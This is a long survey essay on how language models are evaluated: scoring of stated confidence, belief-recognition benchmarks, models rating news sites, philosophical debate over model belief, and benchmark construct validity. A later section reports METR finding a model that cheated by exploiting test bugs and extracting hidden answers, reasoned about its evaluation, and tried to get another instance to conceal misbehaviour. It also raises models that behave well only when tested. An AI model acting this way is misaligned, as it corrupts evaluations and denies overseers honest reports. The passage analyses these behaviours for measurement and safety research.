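Stated percentages can also be scored this way. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leaves the threshold for answering unchanged. The model states its confidence p once, and the software treats this as an answer for every t up to p and as an abstention for every t above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the abstentions contribute p − p². The answers contribute p if they are right and −p if they are wrong. The total is therefore

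- 2p − p², or 1 − (1 − p)², for a right answer
- −p² for a wrong answer.

The score is 1 point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome (the common scoring rule described earlier). A model gets the best average score by stating the true probability that its answer is right.

An evaluator can apply this rule without a theory of belief, because she needs only the threshold, the answer key and the model's output. She would score a simple program that looks up capital cities in a list and prints "I don't know" to everything else in the same way. A good score would justify the same conclusion, that its answers are right often enough to be worth having at that threshold. The instructions use the word "confident", but the marks don't depend on whether anything in the model counts as confidence. Belief becomes relevant only if she says that a model was bluffing when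 it gave a wrong answer, because bluffing involves hiding one's own uncertainty.

The rule doesn't help with ambiguous questions, such as whether a virus is alive when no definition of life is given. Kalai and colleagues exclude cases where an answer seems wrong only because the user meant something else by the question.

### Recognising what someone else believes

Some tests are about the user's beliefs, though they appear to be about the model's. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about the differences between belief, knowledge and fact. In one task the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is "yes" whether or not X is true.

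KaBLE tests how a model handles other people's beliefs, not whether the model has beliefs of its own. A program that always printed "yes" would get full marks on this task.

The published version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The earlier version tested 15 models. Their average accuracy on false beliefs was 54.4% when the belief was the user's own and 80.7% when it was a third person's.

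In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (August 2026) repeated the task with 18 expressions and ten open-weight models. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, and with "I vaguely remember" it was 50 points higher. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

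Nguyen and Salim think the models were instead answering whether X is true, which would explain the reversal. A model that checks a false claim finds that the user was right to doubt it, and is more likely to answer "yes". When models checked the facts in their written reasoning, they answered correctly about false claims 25% of the time, compared with 76% when they didn't. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers told the models not to do it. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for positive expressions such as "I believe" and "I think". Telling the models to check the facts lowered it to 37%.

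So these models could usually recognise a false belief when the instructions made the task clear. The original scores partly measured how the models interpreted an odd question, since someone who says "I believe that X" and then asks about it may well want to know whether X is true. Nguyen and Salim used single-turn questions from one benchmark and tested no closed frontier models, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings or models.

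Whether fact-checking counts as a mistake depends on the model's job. If a patient says she believes antibiotics cure colds, a model taking her medical history should record that belief, while a model advising her on treatment should tell her it is false.

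## Whether models judge or only imitate judgement

The models that Nguyen and Salim tested could get a mark by answering the wrong question, as long as the user's belief happened to be true. Some researchers suspect that much of what looks like judgement in language models is similar, in that the model reaches the same verdict as an expert but in a way that no expert would accept as a justification.

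### Six models and 2,286 news sites

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked for such routes by comparing models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, professional organisations that rate thousands of news websites by explicit rules. NewsGuard, for example, considers whether a site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it.

The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each model the text of one homepage at a time and told it to classify the site as "reliable" or "unreliable", without defining either word. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

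The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated 916 of the sites, and the models often matched more than 90% of its high and low ratings. They disagreed with one another about sites of medium credibility. GPT-4o mini and Gemini had only two labels to choose from, so they could not answer "medium". GPT-4o mini classified 75% of these sites as unreliable, while Gemini divided them more evenly.

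Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models also rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. When the researchers asked which keywords had determined a verdict, the models often gave "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites and "local news" for reliable ones. Keywords that summarised the sites' content were much the same for both groups. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so a model may confuse ordinary conservative journalism with both. They don't conclude that the models favour the left.

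In another test, the models received only a site's web address, not its content. Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

Loru and colleagues then compared a model with ordinary readers. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in assessing sources each evaluated six Italian news sites, reading up to two articles per site. Beforehand, they picked five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. A system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. On the 27 sites that both assessed, the system identified every unreliable site but rejected many reliable ones. The readers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

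Both the readers and the system ranked factual accuracy first. The system usually put transparency about ownership in its top three, while the readers often put it last and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

### What the comparison measured

Loru and colleagues take these results as a sign that models judge claims by their plausibility instead of verifying them, relying on associations between words where people would reason about the content. But they measured verdicts, keywords and rankings, and several other explanations fit those results equally well.

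The test with web addresses shows that the homepage added little to the models' scores. The models had probably learned the reputations of many sites in training. A person who trusts the BBC's website without reading it today also relies on reputation, which is often sensible. The test doesn't show that the models judged by how plausible the text sounded, because a web address contains hardly any text. The political pattern is better evidence that wording influenced the models, since the pattern appears in their errors.

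The models also had little opportunity to verify anything in the experiment. Professional fact-checkers leave a site to find out what other sources say about it. The six models were given only a site's homepage, and the Gemini system could add at most two articles from the same site. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that a homepage may not contain everything NewsGuard considers.

The rankings of criteria are even weaker evidence. The Gemini system ranked its criteria before it had any of the site's content, so the ranking can't show what later decided the verdict. Freedman and Toni found that even the reasons models give along with a choice often differ from the reasons that best predict that choice.

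The experiment also did not show that people reason about the content. Loru and colleagues base that claim on earlier psychological research. In their own study, the untrained readers favoured stylistic criteria and agreed with the experts less than Gemini did. A comparison with NewsGuard's staff at work would have been more informative.

### An argument that models cannot judge

Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers on the news study, defends a more general conclusion with two colleagues. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

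1. A model generates text by a random walk from token to token, following probabilities it has learned.
2. Nothing in this process favours true continuations over false ones. It favours only likely continuations over unlikely ones.
3. Human judgement goes through seven stages, and at each of them a language model has only a mechanical substitute.
4. Therefore language models do not form, hold or revise beliefs, and are not epistemic agents, meaning beings that can know things and make judgements.

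They use "epistemia" for what happens when people rely on such systems. Plausible wording replaces evaluation, and users feel that they know something even though no one has judged it. On this account, epistemia occurs even when the answers are correct.

The first premise correctly describes how a model produces text, but the picture of a walk leaves out most of the calculation. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, point out that the probabilities for the next token depend on the whole context and on representations that the model computes from it in many layers. If they depended only on the current token, the word "bank" would be followed by the same words with the same probabilities in every sentence.

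We could keep the picture of a walk by making each point a whole passage, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ passages of 100 tokens. No computer could store a list of the paths between them, so the model has to calculate the probabilities as it goes. If it has beliefs, they are somewhere in that calculation, which the picture doesn't describe.

### Neurons, tokens and a horse that seemed to add

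A neuroscientist could in principle describe everything in a person's brain as cells sending signals to one another, but few people would conclude that the person has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever call the same kind of inference about language models the "Just an X" fallacy, which is close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* linen and cotton and therefore worthless.

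A more careful sceptic could add that predicting tokens explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that models understand, and if it doesn't, she has assumed that they don't, which is what she was trying to prove.

This reply is too quick, because the sceptic can describe the behaviour neutrally. She can ask why a model prints "unreliable" for some pages and not others, and look for a simple rule that predicts its output. Investigators took this approach with Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, and found that he stopped tapping when his trainer's posture changed.

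Cappelen and Dever agree that Hans couldn't add. But they imagine a mathematician who adjusts each chalk mark in response to his audience's faces. If he can prove minor results this way and then use them to prove major ones, they think he is doing mathematics by an unusual method. Reading faces explains both performances, but Hans's trick worked only in a narrow range of cases, while the mathematician can respond to fine details and produce new proofs.

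So describing a model at the level of tokens doesn't settle whether it judges. We learn more by testing how far its ability extends, especially when the usual cues are missing or misleading.

The second premise, that nothing in the process favours truth, is correct about the random draw, which chooses between "Paris" and "Rome" only by their probabilities. But those probabilities come from training. Cappelen and Dever argue that a model acquires the aim of producing truths because most of the people who wrote its training text were trying to say true things. Their conclusion seems too strong, since the text also includes novels and propaganda, which a model may learn to continue just as well.

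But the premise can fail even if models have no such aim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that, without outside help, a model's output matches the facts only when its probabilities happen to coincide with them. Yet a model gets nearly every capital city right, and a better explanation than coincidence is that the facts influenced what people wrote, which influenced the model. Even if the truth directions that probes find in models' activations track only what people widely accept, they still reflect a difference inside the model that usually goes with truth.

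### Seven things models are supposed to lack

The third premise compares the stages of human judgement with steps in a language model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the differences "fault lines".

| Fault line | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social cues | Start from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens |
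| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no goals of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would otherwise have happened | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice when they are unsure and can withhold judgement | Cannot monitor uncertainty and must always produce an output |
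| Value | Have commitments and face consequences | Only predict text |

Some of these differences are obvious. For example, a reporter who misjudges a source may lose her job, and nothing comparable happens to a model. The other differences in the table need evidence, and the evidence doesn't support all of them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that language models form models of the world. Othello-GPT is a small counterexample, because changing its internal representation of the board changed its moves. Their claim about causal reasoning has more support. They cite studies in which models did much worse on unfamiliar causal relationships, and the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted positions without learning Newton's law of gravitation. The evidence suggests that models have some representations of the world but often also rely on shortcuts.

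The claim about metacognition is too strong. Kadavath and colleagues found information about the accuracy of a model's answers in both its replies and its activations, and Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' stated probabilities predict their decisions. A model must always produce some output, but that output can be "I don't know", which a person who withholds judgement may also say. The weaker claim that models can be bad at withholding judgement would be easier to defend, since GPT-5.5 tended to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one.

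Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves recommend testing whether models abstain when they should. If the architecture made abstaining impossible, every model would fail the test, and there would be little reason to run it.

Cappelen and Dever offer a general way to answer arguments that models can't have some ability because they lack something else. One reply is that the missing thing isn't necessary, and the best evidence for this is a person who has the ability without it. Someone with severe amnesia may remember no events from her own life but still be able to judge whether a sum is correct, so judgement doesn't require such memories. Another reply is that the thing is necessary but models have it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. The evidence about confidence at least partly supports this reply for metacognition.

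They also reverse such arguments. Suppose detectives have good evidence that Smith shot Jones, but someone objects that the murderer must have owned a gun and that most people in the area don't. The detectives can reasonably infer that Smith owned one. Similarly, if we are confident that ChatGPT answers questions, and answering questions requires understanding them, we can infer that it understands them.

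As Cappelen and Dever recognise, which way to argue depends on which claim has the better evidence. With the news sites, Gemini did nearly as well when it had no content to weigh. It would therefore be a mistake to turn the argument around and reason that, because the models assessed the sites and assessing a site requires weighing its content, they must have weighed the content. We can't observe what a model bases its verdicts on in the way we can observe that it gives them.

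### Comparing a person with a component

Cabitza and Colombo criticise the argument too, but unlike Cappelen and Dever, they agree that a language model has no understanding of its own and can't take responsibility for what it generates. They also accept that epistemia is a real danger. They object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has all the support of society with a model deprived of its own support.

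A scientist's conclusions are reliable partly because other people review her papers, repeat her experiments and keep records. On her own, she might mistake a correlation for a cause or be far too confident. The model in the comparison has no search tools, no one to check its answers, and no rules about how anyone may use them. Cabitza and Colombo think that even matching the stages of human judgement to stages of a model's processing is a mistake. In their view, splitting text into tokens isn't a poor version of perception, just as moving a pen isn't a poor version of interpreting a legal argument, even though it is necessary for writing the argument by hand.

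One proposal is to study the whole practice, from the prompt to the person who answers for the consequences. For example, one doctor might ask a general chatbot a question and act on the reply. Another might use the same model in a system that finds the relevant passages of an official guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. The system also requires her to check and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. The second arrangement is more trustworthy, even though the model is the same.

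Quattrociocchi and colleagues do discuss search tools and external memory, but regard them as partial remedies that can make matters worse by making answers more persuasive. An evaluator can test which of them is right about a particular system by planting errors in the model's summaries and counting how many the doctors catch before signing. If the doctors sign nearly everything, the safeguards do little in practice.

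Testing the whole arrangement doesn't replace testing the model. A hospital choosing between two models for the same system needs to know which makes fewer errors and whose errors doctors are more likely to notice.

### Shanahan's caution about words

Shanahan's warning about "knows" and "believes" is different from the claim that models can't judge, though the two are easy to confuse. He doesn't object to someone saying that her phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because she won't try to reason with the phone. The same shorthand is riskier with chatbots, because their replies are so like a person's that people may begin to take the words literally.

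Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and then asks a simple chatbot. Both answer "Burundi", and Alice might say that they both knew. But Bob understands that Alice is asking and what she wants to find out. If she doubted him, he could look at a map, ask someone else or argue the point. The chatbot can do none of these things, so Shanahan thinks it doesn't have beliefs in the full sense.

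He considers it a category mistake to attribute such knowledge to the bare model. A model may register that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but that isn't knowing that something is the case. He thinks it does make sense to ask whether the whole system has such knowledge, and that some future system could have it. He doesn't defend any theory of belief. When he asks whether a system "really" knows something, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about how it works.

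Shanahan thinks a system that can check its sentences against the world is a better candidate for belief than one that can't. Quattrociocchi and colleagues disagree, because they think adding such abilities to a model doesn't create beliefs at all.

Cappelen and Dever object to a passage in which Shanahan says that chatbots lack the shared "form of life" that underlies understanding between people. They argue that many people live in ways their neighbours don't share and can still think and speak. This would be a strong objection to the claim that nothing can think without sharing our way of life, but it has less force against advice about when to use a word.

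An evaluator can report a model's results without deciding whether it judges or only imitates judgement. For example, they can write "The model agreed with NewsGuard on 90% of unreliable sites" instead of "The model knows which sites are unreliable", which encourages readers to assume that the model would also notice if a good site became unreliable.

### Separating the cue from the reason

Suppose a test contains 50 reliable and 50 unreliable sites, and that angry, partisan language appears on 45 of the unreliable sites and 5 of the reliable ones. A model that goes only by the language will get 90 right. A model that checks the sites' claims against the evidence, but makes a mistake one time in ten, will also get about 90 right. The scores match although the grounds are completely different. (Researchers who test moral competence face a similar difficulty, which they call the facsimile problem.)

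The two models differ on the 10 sites where the language and the evidence conflict. The first gets all 10 wrong, and the second gets about 9 right. To find out what a model relies on, the evaluator therefore needs many more such cases than an ordinary sample contains.

She could write them herself, using invented local newspapers so that the model can't rely on a reputation it learned in training. Each item would include a homepage, a few articles and the council documents that the articles cite, because without those documents the model could only guess whether the articles were accurate. She would also have to state that "reliable" means factually accurate. Otherwise a model could reasonably count manipulative language against a newspaper even if its facts were correct.

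| Language | Do the articles match the documents? | Verdict if the model goes by language | Verdict if the model checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Yes | Reliable | Reliable |
| Angry and partisan | Yes | Unreliable | Reliable |
| Sober | No | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Angry and partisan | No | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. In one, a newspaper writes angrily about the mayor but reports the council's spending correctly. In the other, a newspaper writes calmly about "evidence-based" policy but gives figures that don't appear in the documents. The other two rows let her measure the effect of each change separately. If changing the tone alters the verdict in 5 sets out of 50, and changing the figures alters it in 45, the model depends mainly on the figures. She should write some of the angry versions from the left and some from the right,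 because the errors in the news study differed with political leaning.

A good result would rule out only the cue she varied. The model might still be using a different shortcut, such as rating as reliable any article that cites a document by name, and she would need another pair to test for that.

Cappelen and Dever could accept these items, and so could Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who recommend testing models on cases where familiar correlations no longer hold. She would use the same items and score them the same way whether or not the model is an epistemic agent. If a company wants to use the model to screen new sites, it is very important to know what the model relies on, because the owners of an unreliable site can learn to write soberly.

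## What a test score allows one to conclude

The company that wants to screen news sites has a model's score on sites that experts have rated, but needs a conclusion about sites that nobody has rated. Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of intelligence or personality, because they can observe a person's answers but not the property they want to measure, which they call a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct, but psychologists disagree about what kind of evidence is needed.

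### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made the term famous in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of predicted relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. A network for reasoning might predict that people who are good at continuing number sequences are also good at logic puzzles, that people with better working memory reason better, and that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers then check whether the scores correlate where the network predicts a relation and not where it predicts none. If a "reasoning" test correlated as strongly with emotional intelligence as with working memory, either the test or the network would be wrong, and it might be hard to tell which.

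Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test score, rather than of the test itself. A driving-theory exam, for example, may justify the conclusion that a candidate knows the road signs, but not that she can park. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts Kane's version to machine learning. An evaluator first states the conclusion she wants to draw and the assumptions that would justify it. She then looks for evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the conclusion where the evidence is weak. Kane points out that one failed step can ruin the argument, however strong the others are.

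*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defends a simpler account: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. Nobody had magical powers, so a witch-finder's ratings couldn't have measured them, even if they agreed with his colleagues' ratings and the neighbours' suspicions.

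Only this last account always requires the property to exist. Cronbach and Meehl require the predicted relations to hold. Messick and Kane require the assumptions in a particular argument to hold, and these include the property's existence only if the conclusion depends on it.

### "This model believes viruses are not alive"

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 50 questions about viruses, all using the same definition of life, and it treats viruses as non-living in 46 answers. She wants to conclude that the chatbot believes viruses are not alive.

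Following Cronbach and Meehl, she would work out what else the chatbot should do if it has that belief. In conversations where it calls viruses non-living, it should also leave them out of a list of organisms in seawater and correct a pupil who puts one on a poster of living things. Its answers shouldn't depend on which option comes first or on whether the user seems to want agreement. If these predictions hold, she can say that the chatbot believes viruses are not alive, because on this account "belief" means little more than having a place in such a pattern.

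Kane would ask what she plans to do with the conclusion. If a museum needs a chatbot that won't call viruses alive on its labels, "believes" is shorthand for a prediction about what the chatbot will write on labels, so she should test it by having it write labels. She would not need to show that the belief exists unless her conclusion depended on it, as an accusation of lying would.

On Borsboom's account, she has to show that what her test measures exists and causes the answers. She could get the best evidence by changing a candidate state in the model's activations and seeing whether the 46 answers change too. If the answers came from dozens of unrelated habits of wording, there would be no single belief for her test to measure, even if the score predicted the labels perfectly.

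A dispositionalist could reply that the belief does exist, because the pattern of behaviour does. But the pattern includes the answers, so it can't cause them. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) makes a similar point about capabilities: a model's behaviour on one kind of task may correlate with its behaviour on another without causing it. Some philosophers would say that dispositions are causes too, since a glass's fragility helps to explain why it broke. Even so, an inner state is the simplest way to meet Borsboom's second condition.

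### What benchmark designers do in practice

A benchmark is a standard set of items with a scoring method, used to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that only about half of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models, and used GPT-4o mini to screen out irrelevant papers. Twenty-nine experts then checked the remaining 522 and reviewed the 445 that qualified.

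| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32% |
| Estimated uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16% |
| Took items only from readily available data | 12% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Using readily available data can also make a test narrower than it looks. The AIME, a mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

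Bean and colleagues examine in more detail GSM8K, a popular benchmark of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, although scores have probably risen partly because similar questions got into training data. They are more cautious about treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension, so a model could fail one by misreading it.

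The review's percentages are a rough guide to academic practice up to 2024. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify validity, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. An evaluator who borrows a well-known psychological questionnaire may therefore be relying on a measure of unknown validity.

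### Three proposals for doing better

Freiesleben recommends drawing up the network before writing test items. For reasoning, he would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of how human abilities are related. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task in the network, such as continuing sequences, and combine the results into a score for reasoning. They would then check whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts and, if not, revise the benchmarks or the network.

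Freiesleben prefers this approach to Borsboom's because there is little evidence that anything inside a language model corresponds to an ability as broad as reasoning, though researchers have found mechanisms for narrower abilities such as addition. Borsboom objects that no correlation is large enough to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Freiesleben replies that if a capability causes the scores, the scores should show correlations, so a test that lacks them fails on either account.

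Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that good correlations leave open the main question of what, if anything, the score refers to in the model. Lin's dual-validity framework combines the standards psychologists use for tests with those they use for experiments, and requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts mainly needs to show that it sorts them accurately and reliably. One who claims that a model is anxious also needs evidence that models can be anxious.

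Without that evidence, the researcher may have found what Lin calls a measurement phantom, a statistical regularity that looks like a psychological trait. For instance, models sometimes agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. A researcher who asked only about extroversion might report that the model is outgoing when it only tends to agree.

Unreliable answers limit what later studies can show. If a questionnaire's reliability is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest correlation a researcher can expect between its scores and anything else is √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the underlying relation is perfect. Treating 1,000 runs of the questionnaire on one model as 1,000 participants would make the results look far more precise than they are.

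Freiesleben and Lin disagree most about where to begin. Freiesleben starts from theories of human abilities because people will interpret "reasoning" in a model as they do in a person. Lin wants new constructs that keep the theoretical role of the human ones but allow for how differently models work. Under Lin's approach, readers may not notice that a familiar word has a new meaning. If "anxiety" in a chatbot came to mean a tendency to mention threats, most readers would misunderstand a headline about anxious chatbots.

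*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adapts latent factor models, which psychologists often use to explain scores on many tests by a few hidden capabilities plus measurement error. When researchers apply these to language models, the main "capability" they find seems to be mostly a proxy for the language model's size. Kearns therefore proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. Fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it removed this dominant size-related factor. On tests it had not been fitted to, it also predicted scores more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size.

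Differences in model size are a difficulty for Freiesleben's method. Large models are better than small ones at most things, so scores for reasoning, working memory and even emotional intelligence may correlate across a leaderboard just because all three improve with size. An evaluator would have to compare models of similar size or correct for size statistically. The same problem arises with beliefs. Across many models, those that call viruses non-living may also leave them off the seawater list only because larger models have learned more of the textbook. To study beliefs, she would do better to compare many conversations with one model.

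### From "it scored 85%" to "it holds this view"

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference from a score to a conclusion into steps, each with its own assumptions. Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions about classifying organisms, and 170 of its answers are correct according to one textbook. The table applies their steps to this result and adds a first row about marking and a last row about belief.

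| Conclusion | Added assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It scored 85% on these items | The marking follows the stated rules | A check of the marking |
| It will do as well on similar items | The items are a large, fair sample that the model has not already seen | Random sampling, newly written items, a margin of error |
| It will do as well on other tests of classification | The score does not depend on this test's wording or format | Results from other tests, including open questions |
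| It can classify organisms as the textbook does | The tests cover the whole task | A biologist's review of what they leave out |
| A school should use it for revision | The benefits outweigh the harm, and no group of pupils loses out | A trial with pupils |
| It holds the view that viruses are not alive | A particular account of belief is right, and the model fits it | Its behaviour in other settings, its response to evidence and, on some accounts, its internal states |

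The standard error for the second conclusion is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the model would probably score between 80% and 90% on similar items. If the 200 items were ten versions each of 20 questions, the uncertainty could be much greater.

Even careful sampling may not be enough to predict a model's score on new examples. When researchers recreated ImageNet, a famous test of image classification, by following the original method, models performed about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. So an evaluator may be justified in concluding that one model is better than another, even if she can't justify claiming that either will score 85%.

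The school, like the textbook publisher, can make its decision without the last row. An evaluator who does need that row would need more than extra questions of the same kind. The score is an average over 200 questions, perhaps only one of them about viruses. Even a model that got every question right might just be giving the book's answers, like the student who privately thinks viruses are alive. To conclude that the model holds a view, the evaluator needs different items, such as debates in which the textbook answer has no special advantage, and she has to say which account of belief she is using.

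### Three time horizons for one model

Even the first row of the table can be difficult, because someone has to decide what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

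METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as trying to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
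|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person ten hours. It solves 8 fairly, fails 6 and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 40% (8/20) if cheating counts as failure, 57% (8/14) if the evaluator excludes the 6 cheating attempts, and 70% (14/20) if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so the same attempts would put the time horizon below ten hours under the first rule and above ten hours under the other two.

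Each way of scoring cheating has a weakness if the aim is to learn what the model could do within the rules. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task fairly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to writing the program. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the rest are typical, and in METR's case it removed all the data for several informative long tasks. A company that wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure, while someone worried about a model breaking into computer systems may want to study the successful exploits separately.

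METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It still concludes that the model's abilities in software and research are not far beyond those of other leading models, but it bases this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

Choosing between these scoring rules does not require settling what GPT-5.6 Sol believed or intended. METR defines "cheating" by what the model does and what the task allows, though the word may suggest a guilty mind.

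### Can evaluators stop at the outputs?

Some people think evaluators never need to attribute epistemic states to a model. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that language models have beliefs but argues that we can still assess whether their claims are justified. If a chatbot with no access to delivery records tells a customer that her package will arrive on Tuesday, its claim is unjustified. She may stay home all day waiting for the package, whether or not the chatbot believes what it told her.

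Assessing the wording can also reveal a fault that measures of calibration miss. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70% in its answers to 50 questions, and 35 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", a user can't tell these answers from ones that are almost certain. DeVilling proposes comparing how confident a reply sounds with how well the evidence supports it:

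Φ = expressed confidence / support from evidence

A Φ near 1 means the wording matches the support. If an evaluator rates the wording at 0.9 and the support at 0.3, Φ is 3, so the reply is worded too strongly.

DeVilling admits that support is hard to measure. An evaluator could compare replies with trusted sources, but the result would depend on which sources she picks. In the package example, she only has to find out whether the chatbot has access to the delivery records. For "Viruses are not alive", she might have to investigate what the model learned in training, which would mean looking beyond its outputs even if she never used the word "belief".

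The best opposing argument is that attributing beliefs to a model helps evaluators predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested. They can infer this from its past answers only if whatever produced those answers still operates in the new situation. Attributing a belief is one way to describe that cause, and it gives definite predictions. For example, Smolin and Wilder's single number predicted the best models' decisions even in a subject they hadn't used to fit their formula.

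Someone who shares DeVilling's view can accept the predictions and call the number a tendency. An interpretationist would answer that a stable tendency of this kind is a belief if it predicts enough. As long as both would run the same tests and expect the same results, the evaluator doesn't have to choose between them.

An evaluator has to look beyond test outputs when a model might behave differently because it is being tested. Suppose two models complete 500 test tasks without cheating. One no longer cheats at all, while the other has learned to recognise tests and cheats only elsewhere. Their test outputs are the same, so an evaluator who looks at nothing else has to give both the same verdict.

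METR takes this possibility seriously. It saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was still easy to detect. If future models showed much less of it, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to hide it. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

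An evaluator could respond by making her tests harder to recognise, but she would still be assessing outputs. She could also look for an internal state that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, change it, and see whether the model starts to cheat. If it did, she would have to withdraw her conclusion that the model follows the rules outside the test, although its score on the 500 tasks would stay the same.

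## Evaluations of honesty and moral competence

A model that follows the rules only when it recognises a test may seem dishonest. Whether it is dishonest depends on more than its outputs, because an honest speaker can say something false by mistake. Suppose a guide tells visitors that the museum closes at six when it closes at five. If she misread the timetable, she was wrong but didn't lie. She lied only if she thought it didn't close at six.

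### How MASK looks for lies

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying in a standard way, as saying something you believe to be false and intending your audience to accept it as true. They argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so a model can seem to become more honest just by learning more facts. Their benchmark scores honesty and accuracy separately.

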